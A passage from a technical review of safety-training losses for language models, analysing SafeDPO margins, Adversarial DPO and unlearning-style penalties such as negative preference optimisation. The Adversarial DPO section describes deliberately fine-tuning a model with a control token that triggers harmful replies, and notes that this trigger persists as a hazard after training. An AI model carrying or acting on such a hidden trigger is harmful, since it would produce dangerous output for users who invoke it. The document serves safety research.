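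The growth is extreme at the settings used for the main experiments, $C=30$ and $\lambda=0.2$. On the first step, $R_\theta$ is $e^{30}$ for a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser, so the formula gives a multiplier of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe responses. Training clips the gradient norm at 10, and without some such limit the updates would surely be unusable. Even with clipping, a single mixed pair would far outweigh the helpfulness comparisons in its batch until its gap came close to 30. The derivation shows that every generator has the same optimum, but it does not rule out this imbalance during training.

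### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts start from the same penalised objective, which Nguyen and colleagues credit to the SafeDPO work. They differ in when $C$ becomes infinite. Kim and colleagues take the limit before deriving the loss, so their loss applies to relabelled data, whereas Nguyen and colleagues derive the loss with $C$ finite, so theirs applies to the original helpfulness labels. Nguyen and colleagues describe the logistic version as exactly the SafeDPO objective. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the same when $\Delta=C$, but the losses on actual pairs differ. In the table, $u$ is always the gap between the response that annotators found more helpful and the other one, before any swap.

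| More helpful response | Other response | Finite penalty, original labels | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | $-\log\sigma(u-C)$ | $-\log\sigma(u-\Delta)$ |
| Unsafe | Safe | $-\log\sigma(u+C)$ | $-\log\sigma(-u-\Delta)$ |
| Safe | Safe | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | $-\log\sigma(u)$ |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | No loss; pair dropped |

The most important case is the second row, where the unsafe response won on helpfulness. The finite-penalty loss still pushes that response up weakly, while SafeDPO pushes it down hard. The optimal policy under a finite penalty also leaves an unsafe response some probability, which depends on $C$, while SafeDPO's optimal policy gives it none, whatever the value of $\Delta$.

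The BSO experiments, however, swap and drop pairs by the same rule as SafeDPO instead of using the original labels, and keep what Nguyen and colleagues call a moderate $C$ in the loss. They justify this by arguing that a large $C$ makes the factor $e^{C}$ numerically unstable, and that any $C$ above the largest difference in reward reverses the preference in a mixed pair anyway.

This step goes further than a finite penalty justifies. In the example with $C=3$, the safe answer's penalised reward is 2 higher than the unsafe answer's, so it should be preferred in 88% of comparisons. Relabelling makes it preferred in all of them. $R_{\text{data}}$ is then zero for every mixed pair, the ideal gap is infinite again, and $C$ no longer determines the optimum. With the logistic generator, the practical version of BSO is the same as SafeDPO.

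The theory therefore supports either a margin on the original labels or relabelling without a margin. In practice, both methods combine relabelling with a margin, which neither derivation produces. The justification for the combination is Kim and colleagues' third proposition, which shows that the margin does no harm at the optimum, along with any support from the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues are right that the margin arises naturally from the penalised reward, but their explanation applies to a different loss from the one they use in training.

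Kim and colleagues tested a loss very close to the pure finite-penalty loss as an ablation. They added $\Delta=10$ to DPO and kept the original helpfulness labels. Measured with the cost model from their main evaluation, the harmless ratio rose from 38.6% to 51.6%, while SafeDPO with the same margin reached 97%. At their $\beta$ of 0.1, the theoretical optimum would have made unsafe responses rarer by a factor of $e^{100}$, so training ended far from it.

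In another variant, they discarded every pair with an unsafe winner but kept the margin of 10, and the harmless ratio was 62%. That dataset differs from SafeDPO's only in lacking the flipped pairs, so those pairs account for the remaining 35 points. A likely reason is that an unsafe answer beats a safe one on helpfulness mainly when the request itself is harmful. If so, the flipped pairs are the ones that train the model to prefer refusing dangerous requests.

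## Adding a third, unsafe response to the loss

A safety margin changes how strongly training acts on a pair of responses, but it does not directly address harmful text that appears in neither. *Adversarial DPO* (Kim and Lee, 2024) adds a third, unsafe response to every training example. The model writes this response itself and is then trained to make it less likely. Kim and Lee expected harmful responses that the model could produce itself to be more useful for training than harmful text from elsewhere.

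### Making the training triples

The procedure has four steps before the new loss comes in.

1. Fine-tune a base model, here Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on ordinary dialogues together with about 8,000 dialogues that end in an unsafe reply. In the unsafe dialogues a special control token follows the user's message, so the model learns to associate that token with harmful replies.
2. Freeze a copy of the result. Without the control token it serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With the token in the prompt, the same weights serve as the "toxic model" $\pi_{\text{tox}}$.
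3. For each new prompt, sample two responses without the token and one with it.
4. Ask a stronger chat model which of the two ordinary responses is better. The winner becomes $y_w$, the loser $y_l$, and the response sampled with the token becomes $y_t$.

The unsafe dialogues came from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and labelled the results. The ordinary ones came from about 16,000 of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, of which 40% were used for fine-tuning and the rest supplied prompts for the triples. The judge was the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Kim and Lee instructed it to look for a response that was coherent, helpful, not toxic and not evasive, and they dropped a prompt when it found both responses acceptable or neither.

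With this pipeline, nobody has to write or collect a harmful answer to each prompt, but the judge never evaluates the third response. That response counts as unsafe because of how the model produced it, regardless of its content. In an example triple from Kim and Lee, the user asks how to make crystal meth. The preferred response refuses, and the rejected one agrees to share what it knows and asks for more detail. The "toxic" response disclaims any experience with methamphetamine and offers to talk about psychedelics instead. This is not a good answer, but the rejected response is arguably more dangerous. Anyone repeating the method should run a safety classifier over the third responses before training on them.

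The control token remains a hazard after training. The triples train the model on prompts without the token, so the loss does not directly remove the behaviour that the token triggers. Kim and Lee warn that a user could trigger it by accident or on purpose, and recommend monitoring the outputs before deployment and strict controls on use. Developers would at least need to block the token in user input.

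### The loss and its gradient

Adversarial DPO puts two gaps inside one sigmoid:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma(R_\beta+R_\gamma)\big],$$

$$R_\beta=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big),$$

$$R_\gamma=\gamma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big).$$

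$R_\beta$ is the ordinary DPO gap $u_\theta$. $R_\gamma$ looks different because its fractions are upside down. Turning them over gives

$$R_\gamma=\gamma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}\Big),$$

which is another DPO gap. The unsafe response takes the place of the rejected one, $\gamma$ takes the place of $\beta$, and the toxic model takes the place of the reference model.

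With $g_w$, $g_l$ and $g_t$ for the gradients of the three log-probabilities, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\sigma\big(-(R_\beta+R_\gamma)\big)\,\big((\beta+\gamma)\,g_w-\beta\,g_l-\gamma\,g_t\big)\Big].$$

A training step pushes the preferred response up with strength $\beta+\gamma$, the rejected one down with strength $\beta$, and the unsafe one down with strength $\gamma$. At the best settings that Kim and Lee found, $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$, these strengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training therefore pushes the unsafe response down less strongly than the rejected one, even though the purpose of the method is to penalise unsafe responses.

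The three coefficients sum to zero, so the loss does not change if all three responses become less likely by the same factor. Adversarial DPO therefore has no more built-in protection against likelihood displacement than DPO.

Because both gaps are added inside one sigmoid, a large value of one can offset a low value of the other. Suppose the policy ranks the two ordinary responses wrongly, with $R_\beta=-2$, but has moved far from the toxic model on this prompt, with $R_\gamma=5$. Plain DPO would give this pair a gradient weight of 0.88. Here the sum is 3, so the weight is 0.05 and training does little to correct the order. Similarly, a well-learned ordinary pair can weaken the training signal against the unsafe response.

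### Where the published derivation fails

The loss plainly does what its name promises to the three texts in a triple. What it does to the policy as a whole is a separate matter, and the derivation is supposed to settle it. Kim and Lee start from this objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)-D_\theta\big]-\mathbb E_{y_t\sim\pi_{\text{tox}}}\big[p(x,y_t)-D_t\big].$$

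The first average is the usual reward with its KL term. In the second, $p$ is a penalty for unsafe responses. $D_\theta$ and $D_t$ are written as KL divergences, but the derivation then replaces them with log-ratios at the sampled responses, $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ and $\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}$.

#### The objective pulls towards the toxic model

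Because $y_t$ is sampled from the frozen toxic model, the average of $p(x,y_t)$ does not depend on the policy. The penalty therefore has no effect on the optimum.

The other part of the second average does depend on the policy:

$$\mathbb E_{y_t\sim\pi_{\text{tox}}}\Big[\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}\Big]=-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tox}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

The objective adds this quantity and maximises the total, so it favours a *small* divergence from the toxic model. Up to a constant, the term is the average log-probability that the policy gives to toxic samples. Maximising it is therefore the same as supervised fine-tuning on harmful text, with weight $\gamma$.

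The prose around the equation has the same problem. Kim and Lee want to maximise $D_t$, which they describe as evaluating how likely the policy is to generate a response that came from the toxic model. Taken literally, maximising that likelihood is the opposite of their aim. If $D_t$ is read as a complete divergence, $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{tox}})$, maximising it would push the policy away from the toxic model as intended, but then the average has to run over the policy's own responses and the later steps no longer apply.

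#### The solution has no normaliser

The appendix combines the two averages into one and writes the objective as the average logarithm of a ratio. It then says that the optimum makes the ratio equal to one, which gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_t\mid x)^{\gamma/\beta}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)^{\gamma/\beta}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-p(x,y_t)}{\beta}\Big).$$

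In the standard derivation this kind of step is valid because the normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the average log-ratio a true KL divergence.

Here neither side of the equation is a probability distribution, and there is no $Z(x)$. The average can fall below zero, because adding a constant to $r$ lowers it by that constant divided by $\beta$, whatever the policy is. Equality between the two sides therefore need not minimise the average.

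The equation also gives the penalty the wrong effect. Solving it for the unsafe response's probability shows that $\pi^*(y_t\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)\,e^{p(x,y_t)/\gamma}$, so a larger penalty makes the response *more* likely. The penalty $p$ therefore behaves as a second reward, and the final loss uses it as one by training the policy to have a higher $p$ on the preferred response than on the unsafe one.

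#### A sign flips in the appendix

Solving the same equation for $R=r(x,y)-p(x,y_t)$, with the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, should give

$$R=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)}.$$

The main text gives this formula, and the appendix derives it in combined form. But when the appendix splits the logarithm into two terms, it inverts the second fraction, putting $\pi_\theta$ in the numerator. The error carries through to the appendix's last equation, which Kim and Lee describe as equivalent to the main loss. As printed, that equation equals $-\log\sigma(R_\beta-R_\gamma)$.

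Anyone who codes the method from the appendix will get coefficients of $\beta-\gamma$ for the preferred response, $-\beta$ for the rejected one and $+\gamma$ for the unsafe one. At the published settings, a training step would raise the probability of the unsafe response with strength 0.2 and that of the preferred response with strength 0.1. The main-text loss is the one to use, and the fall in toxicity that Kim and Lee report suggests that they used it too.

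#### The comparison is not one that anybody made

Even with the sign corrected, the last step is odd because it applies the Bradley–Terry model to a comparison that nobody made. The derivation gives the winning side the score $r(x,y_w)-p(x,y_t)$ and the losing side $r(x,y_l)-p(x,y_w)$, so each score combines a response to produce with another to avoid. The judge compared only $y_w$ with $y_l$, and the pipeline treated $y_w$ as better than $y_t$ by assumption.

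Two separate comparisons would have a joint probability of $\sigma(R_\beta)\,\sigma(R_\gamma)$, so the loss would have two terms, each with its own gradient weight. The composite scores instead produce a single sigmoid, in which one gap can hide the other.

### What repulsion from the toxic model would require

The intended objective is easy to write down. It keeps the KL term for the reference model and rewards distance from the toxic model, with both averages over the policy's own responses:

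$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{tox}}).$$

Expanding the two divergences and collecting the terms in $\log\pi_\theta$ gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[h(x,y)\big]-(\beta-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

$$h(x,y)=r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{tox}}(y\mid x).$$

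The second term is $\beta-\gamma$ times the entropy of the policy, which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. If $\gamma<\beta$, the spread counts in the policy's favour, and the solution has the familiar exponential form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}\;\pi_{\text{tox}}(y\mid x)^{-\gamma}\;e^{r(x,y)}\Big)^{1/(\beta-\gamma)}.$$

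The penalty lowers the probability of responses that the toxic model is likely to produce, as intended, but it also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model on harmless text. When the two frozen models assign a response the same probability, the formula reduces to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta-\gamma)}$. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$, reward then influences the policy as strongly as if $\beta$ were 0.1.

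At $\gamma=\beta$ the entropy term disappears, and the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest $h$. If $\gamma>\beta$, the objective penalises spreading probability across responses, so a single response again gets all of it. That response may not be a good one. If both frozen models give a text log-probability $-\ell$, its score is $r+(\gamma-\beta)\,\ell$, which grows as the text becomes less likely. Long gibberish therefore scores higher than any sensible answer, and if responses can be arbitrarily long, there is no best response.

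The condition $\gamma<\beta$ has a close counterpart in work on steering models without training them. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) find the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences from several models. A negative weight pushes the distribution away from a model. Their solution averages the models' log-probabilities with those weights, and it holds only if the weights have a positive sum. Here the weights are $\beta$ and $-\gamma$, so the sum is positive when $\gamma<\beta$. Dekoninck and colleagues note that with a negative sum the problem becomes maximising a KL divergence, which has no useful answer.

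One of their examples takes a model prompted to sound like a child and subtracts 0.6 times a model prompted to sound like an adult, so the weights sum to 0.4. DExperts, an earlier method that fits their framework, avoids this issue by subtracting a small model trained on undesirable text and adding one trained on desirable text with the same weight. The sum therefore stays at one however strong the steering is.

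The repulsion objective also has a proper DPO loss. If we solve the formula for $r$ and take the difference between a preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, we get $-\log\sigma(R_\beta-R_\gamma)$, where the same unsafe text is both $y_l$ and $y_t$. This is the misprinted loss in the appendix. With two distinct responses, it is safe as long as $\gamma<\beta$, because the pushes of $-\beta$ and $+\gamma$ fall on the same text and the net push is downward. With three distinct responses, as in adversarial DPO, the upward push falls on the unsafe response.

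### The problem that the published loss does solve

Using the same text for $y_l$ and $y_t$ also shows which problem lies behind the published loss. The expression inside the sigmoid becomes the difference, between $y_w$ and $y_l$, of

$$(\beta+\gamma)\log\pi_\theta-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{tox}}.$$

That is the reward implied by an objective with two KL terms of the same sign:

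$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{tox}}).$$

The toxic model is a second reference model, and the objective holds the policy near both. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the exact solution for any number of reference models, and its appendix gives the matching DPO loss. In the notation used here, the solution is

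$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}\;\pi_{\text{tox}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\;e^{r(x,y)}\Big)^{1/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

At the published settings this amounts to DPO with a strength of 0.5 against a blended reference model, a weighted geometric mean that is 60% ordinary model and 40% toxic model. (An earlier method, *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), optimised a lower bound instead because its derivation found no closed form.)

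The three-response example from the previous section shows how much these objectives differ. The helpfulness rewards are still 1, 0 and 2, and $\beta$ is still 1. In addition, $\gamma=0.5$ and the toxic model gives the unsafe answer a probability of 0.90.

| Response | Reference model | Toxic model | Optimal, no toxic term | Objective as published | True repulsion | Two reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
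| Safe answer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Repulsion lowers the unsafe answer from 0.78 to 0.52, whereas both the published objective and the two-reference objective raise it. Repulsion also makes the refusal rarer relative to the safe answer, because it makes the policy more sensitive to reward. The penalty behind the safety margin did not change the ratio of refusals to safe answers.

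The table does not show that adversarial DPO trains a toxic model, because it uses a reward for helpfulness alone, under which the unsafe answer scores best. In the actual triples, the unsafe response $y_t$ always loses, so the loss keeps falling as that response's probability approaches zero, whichever frozen model is in the denominator. SafeDPO's optimum does not depend on its margin for the same reason. The method's safety comes from including $y_t$ as a loser in every triple. The toxic model's probabilities contribute nothing to that safety, although the derivation presents them as the source of the penalty.

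The match with the two-reference problem is exact only when $y_l$ and $y_t$ are the same response. When all three responses differ, the trainable part of the loss still compares the preferred response with a weighted average of the other two, but the constants from the frozen models no longer correspond to that comparison.

In practice, the rejected response is often also the unsafe one, because a developer can simply put unsafe text in the rejected position. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes preference data built this way. For harmful prompts, the rejected responses are unsafe outputs, which the team obtained with jailbreak templates or by prompting models directly and using a safety classifier to find the harmful answers. For safe prompts, the rejected responses are needless refusals. Ordinary pairs like these already train the model to make unsafe text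 less likely, and the pairs with safe prompts explicitly discourage over-refusal. Adding a third response lets developers train on helpfulness and safety for the same prompt in one example.

Some evidence casts doubt on whether a second reference model is useful in itself. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters against seven reference models, on samples of 5,000 preference pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, six of the seven, each used alone in DPO, did better than every method that combined them. On another dataset with longer responses, the original combination methods failed within five batches because the gradients became undefined. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that competing KL terms may pull the gradient in contradictory directions, and they conclude that most of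 the training signal comes from the preference pairs. They measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs correctly, which is not a test of safety, and none of their reference models was deliberately harmful. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that adding the toxic model as a reference would help.

### Why the toxic model shrinks the gradient weight

The directions $g_w$, $g_l$ and $g_t$ in a DPO update depend only on the policy, and the frozen models affect only the gradient weight. Liu and colleagues describe the reference model as an anchor that keeps updates in a controlled range, while *Pre-DPO* (2025) calls it a data weight adjuster. The second description is more useful here because it also describes what the toxic model does after generating the unsafe responses.

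Write $\rho_w$, $\rho_l$ and $\rho_t$ for the log-ratios of the three responses against the ordinary reference model. The expression inside the sigmoid can then be split into a part that changes during training and a part that does not:

$$R_\beta+R_\gamma=(\beta+\gamma)\rho_w-\beta\rho_l-\gamma\rho_t+b,$$

$$b=\gamma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\Big).$$

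At the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so all three log-ratios are zero. $R_\beta$ is therefore zero, and $R_\gamma$ equals the offset $b$.

This offset is normally positive. The unsafe response came from the toxic model, so that model usually finds it more likely than the reference model does. The preferred response came from the reference model, so the opposite usually holds. If both were plain samples, the average offset would be exactly

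$$\gamma\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tox}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_{\text{tox}})\big),$$

which cannot be negative. Kim and Lee sampled the unsafe responses at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common, and the judge selected the preferred ones, so the formula is only a guide. Individual triples can have a negative offset.

A positive offset $b$ lowers the initial loss, as if the policy had already learned part of the triple. This reduction reflects the fact that the policy was less toxic than the toxic model before training began. With $b=1.4$, the first gradient weight is $\sigma(-1.4)=0.20$, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO.

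A safety margin has the opposite sign, so a margin of 1.4 raises the first weight to 0.80.

The table compares the losses when $y_l$ and $y_t$ are the same response, so each loss has a single gap $\rho_w-\rho_l$. The last column shows how much the trainable part must grow before the weight falls to 0.1.

| Loss | Inside the sigmoid | First weight | Growth until the weight is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
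| DPO | $\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)$ | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Safety margin of 1.4 | $\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)-1.4$ | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| True repulsion, $b=1.4$ | $(\beta-\gamma)(\rho_w-\rho_l)-b$ | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial DPO, $b=1.4$ | $(\beta+\gamma)(\rho_w-\rho_l)+b$ | 0.20 | 0.8 |

True repulsion is DPO with a safety margin that varies from pair to pair and is larger where the toxic model stands out more. This margin makes training push longer on the examples concerned. Adversarial DPO has a margin of the same size but the opposite sign, so it lets training stop sooner on those examples, even though both methods are called penalties on unsafe responses.

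Small differences per token can produce an offset of 1.4. At $\gamma=0.2$, this offset requires a total log-probability difference of 7 across the two responses, which two 35-token responses reach with an average difference of 0.1 per token. At 0.5 per token, the offset would be 7 and the first weight below 0.001, so the triple would contribute almost nothing. These figures follow from the formulas. Kim and Lee did not report the offsets or gradient weights in their runs, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

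The offset might help. It is smallest when the ordinary model is nearly as likely as the toxic model to give the unsafe response, and those responses are the most worth training against. A blatantly toxic response that the ordinary model would almost never produce gets a large offset and little training. This fits Kim and Lee's idea of concentrating on harm the model might plausibly produce. But the same weight also multiplies the comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$, so when the unsafe response is blatantly toxic, the policy also learns less about which ordinary answer is better, for no good reason.

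Smaller weights could also make training look more stable, since smaller updates move the policy less, but this depends on the optimiser. Adam and similar optimisers rescale gradients, which largely cancels any reduction that is uniform across triples and leaves the shift in relative influence between them.

The offset depends only on the frozen models, so calculating $b$ for every triple before training and checking its distribution takes little compute. Triples with $b$ above 4 start with weights below 0.02. If there are many of them, a smaller $\gamma$ or shorter responses would help. A more direct fix is to replace $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in $R_\gamma$. The toxic model still generates the unsafe responses and the update directions stay the same, but every triple starts with a weight of 0.5. Kim and Lee do not report this variant, which would separate the effect of the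 third response from that of the offset.

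## Putting the penalty in a separate term

Adversarial DPO puts the ordinary comparison and the penalty inside one sigmoid, so progress on either one weakens the training signal for the other. Moving the penalty outside the sigmoid removes that coupling. The loss is then a sum,

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{base}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{pen}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{base}}$ trains the policy on preferred responses or on pairs, $\mathcal L_{\text{pen}}$ depends only on the probability of an unwanted response $y_t$, and $\lambda\ge0$ sets the balance. The penalty now has a gradient weight of its own and has to stop by itself, because the base loss no longer limits it.

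### Why the push has to fade

The obvious penalty is the log-probability of the unwanted response, $\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)$. Its gradient is $g_t$ with a constant weight of 1. Minimising it reverses the objective of ordinary language-model training, and researchers call this gradient ascent.

This loss has no minimum. It falls as much when the response's probability drops from $10^{-50}$ to $10^{-55}$ as when it drops from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$, although the first change has no practical effect on the model's output. Training still keeps changing the parameters, which every other response also depends on.

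Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The task was unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, in this case some of those authors. With the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, gradient ascent improved forgetting for a short time. Then the model's general performance dropped to zero, the forgetting score fell too, and the output turned into gibberish. Stopping early can avoid this collapse, but the right time to stop varied between cases without a clear pattern.

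A usable penalty needs a loss with a lower bound and a gradient that shrinks to zero as the response becomes unlikely. Gradient ascent does damage because its steps never get smaller. Capping the size of each step would not solve the problem, since gradient ascent already has a cap in a sense. Its gradient with respect to a token's logit (the score that goes into the softmax) never exceeds 1.

### Unlikelihood: one token at a time

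Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed such a penalty to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They penalised tokens that had already appeared in the context. For an unsafe response, the penalised tokens are the response's own. With $p_i$ for the probability of its $i$-th token given the prompt and the tokens before it, the loss and gradient are

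$$\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}=-\frac{1}{|y_t|}\sum_i\log(1-p_i),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}=\frac{1}{|y_t|}\sum_i\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_i,$$

where $|y_t|$ is the number of tokens.

The weight $p_i/(1-p_i)$ goes to zero as $p_i$ does, as it should. It becomes very large when $p_i$ is close to 1, but the gradient with respect to the token's logit is $p_i$ before averaging, so it stays finite.

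Unlikelihood's push on each token equals the token's probability, which is a problem for safety. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.99, and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.01. In a harmful answer, the tokens with the highest probability are often the second half of a word or a preposition that grammar requires. Unlikelihood pushes hardest on these, although they have little to do with the harm. Gradient ascent gives each token a push of $1-p_i$ instead, so it pushes hardest on the least likely tokens.

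Unlikelihood also does not control which tokens receive the probability it removes. The logits of all other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain most, including synonyms that continue the same harmful answer. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the method for raising the probability of irrelevant tokens. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues that, when the penalised token is very likely, training will lower the probability of the correct token to shrink the gradient. That argument is weak because gradient descent reduces the loss, not the size of the gradient, and the formula always raises the correct token's logit.

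Applying the same formula to the whole response, as $-\log(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x))$, would have almost no effect on training. A response of 100 tokens may have a probability around $e^{-50}$ even when its individual tokens are quite likely, and the gradient weight would be about as small.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues start from DPO and delete the preferred response. With $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio of the unwanted response, their loss is

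$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho_t),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=2\,\sigma(\beta\rho_t)\,g_t.$$

This is a DPO comparison between the unwanted response and an imaginary preferred response whose implicit reward is fixed at zero. The loss is never negative. The weight on the unwanted response's gradient starts at 1, the same as in gradient ascent, and falls as the response becomes less likely relative to the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.54 when the log-ratio is $-10$, 0.24 at $-20$ and 0.01 at $-50$.

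Once the log-ratio is well below zero, the weight is roughly $2e^{\beta\rho_t}$, so each further fall makes the next one slower. At $\beta=0.1$, every drop of 10 takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples. The distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimisation. The two methods coincide as $\beta$ goes to zero, so a very small $\beta$ removes the slowdown.

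The proof covers plain gradient descent. The TOFU experiments used AdamW, which rescales gradients, but forgetting still rose and then levelled off. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only negative preference optimisation combined with ordinary training on the remaining data achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving general performance. Raising the weight of the ordinary training from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this training preserves sentence structure while the penalty removes specific facts. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again.

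Learning to refuse differs from unlearning an invented author, but the penalty does reduce harmful answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares defences on Mistral-7B, using adversarial prompts from the same distribution as the training data. The attack success rate, the share of these prompts that got a harmful answer, was 37.27% without a defence, 15.75% after DPO and 3.45% after negative preference optimisation. A model can get a low rate by declining politely, by refusing everything or by no longer making sense, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the penalty is a better way to train a chat model.

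#### SimNPO and the choice of yardstick

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to measuring progress against the reference model. At the first step every example has a weight of 1, whether the model has memorised it strongly or barely knows it, so training begins as gradient ascent and loses general performance early. Later, an example that was unlikely from the start still gets pushed down relative to its own starting point, for no benefit. Their alternative, SimNPO, uses the average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell_t=\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)$:

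$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\bar\ell_t-\gamma),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{2}{|y_t|}\,\sigma(\beta\bar\ell_t+\gamma)\,g_t.$$

The constant $\gamma\ge0$ is a margin that delays the fading. It is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in adversarial DPO. Fan and colleagues normally set the margin to zero, in which case the weight never exceeds $1/|y_t|$.

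The two methods stop at quite different points. For a 300-token response, the weight in negative preference optimisation with $\beta=0.1$ falls to 0.1 when the log-ratio reaches about $-29$, which takes an average fall of only 10% in each token's probability. The weight in SimNPO with $\beta=1$ and no margin falls to a tenth of its maximum only when the typical token has a probability of about 5%. This threshold is an absolute probability that is the same for long and short responses and very low for fluent text.

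| Penalty | Weight on the gradient | At the start | As the response becomes very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood (per token, before averaging) | $p_i/(1-p_i)$ | Highest on predictable tokens | Falls to 0 where $p_i$ does |
| Negative preference optimisation | $2\sigma(\beta\rho_t)$ | 1 | Falls to 0 |
| SimNPO, $\gamma=0$ | $\frac{2}{\lvert y_t\rvert}\sigma(\beta\bar\ell_t)$ | Below $1/\lvert y_t\rvert$ | Falls towards 0 |

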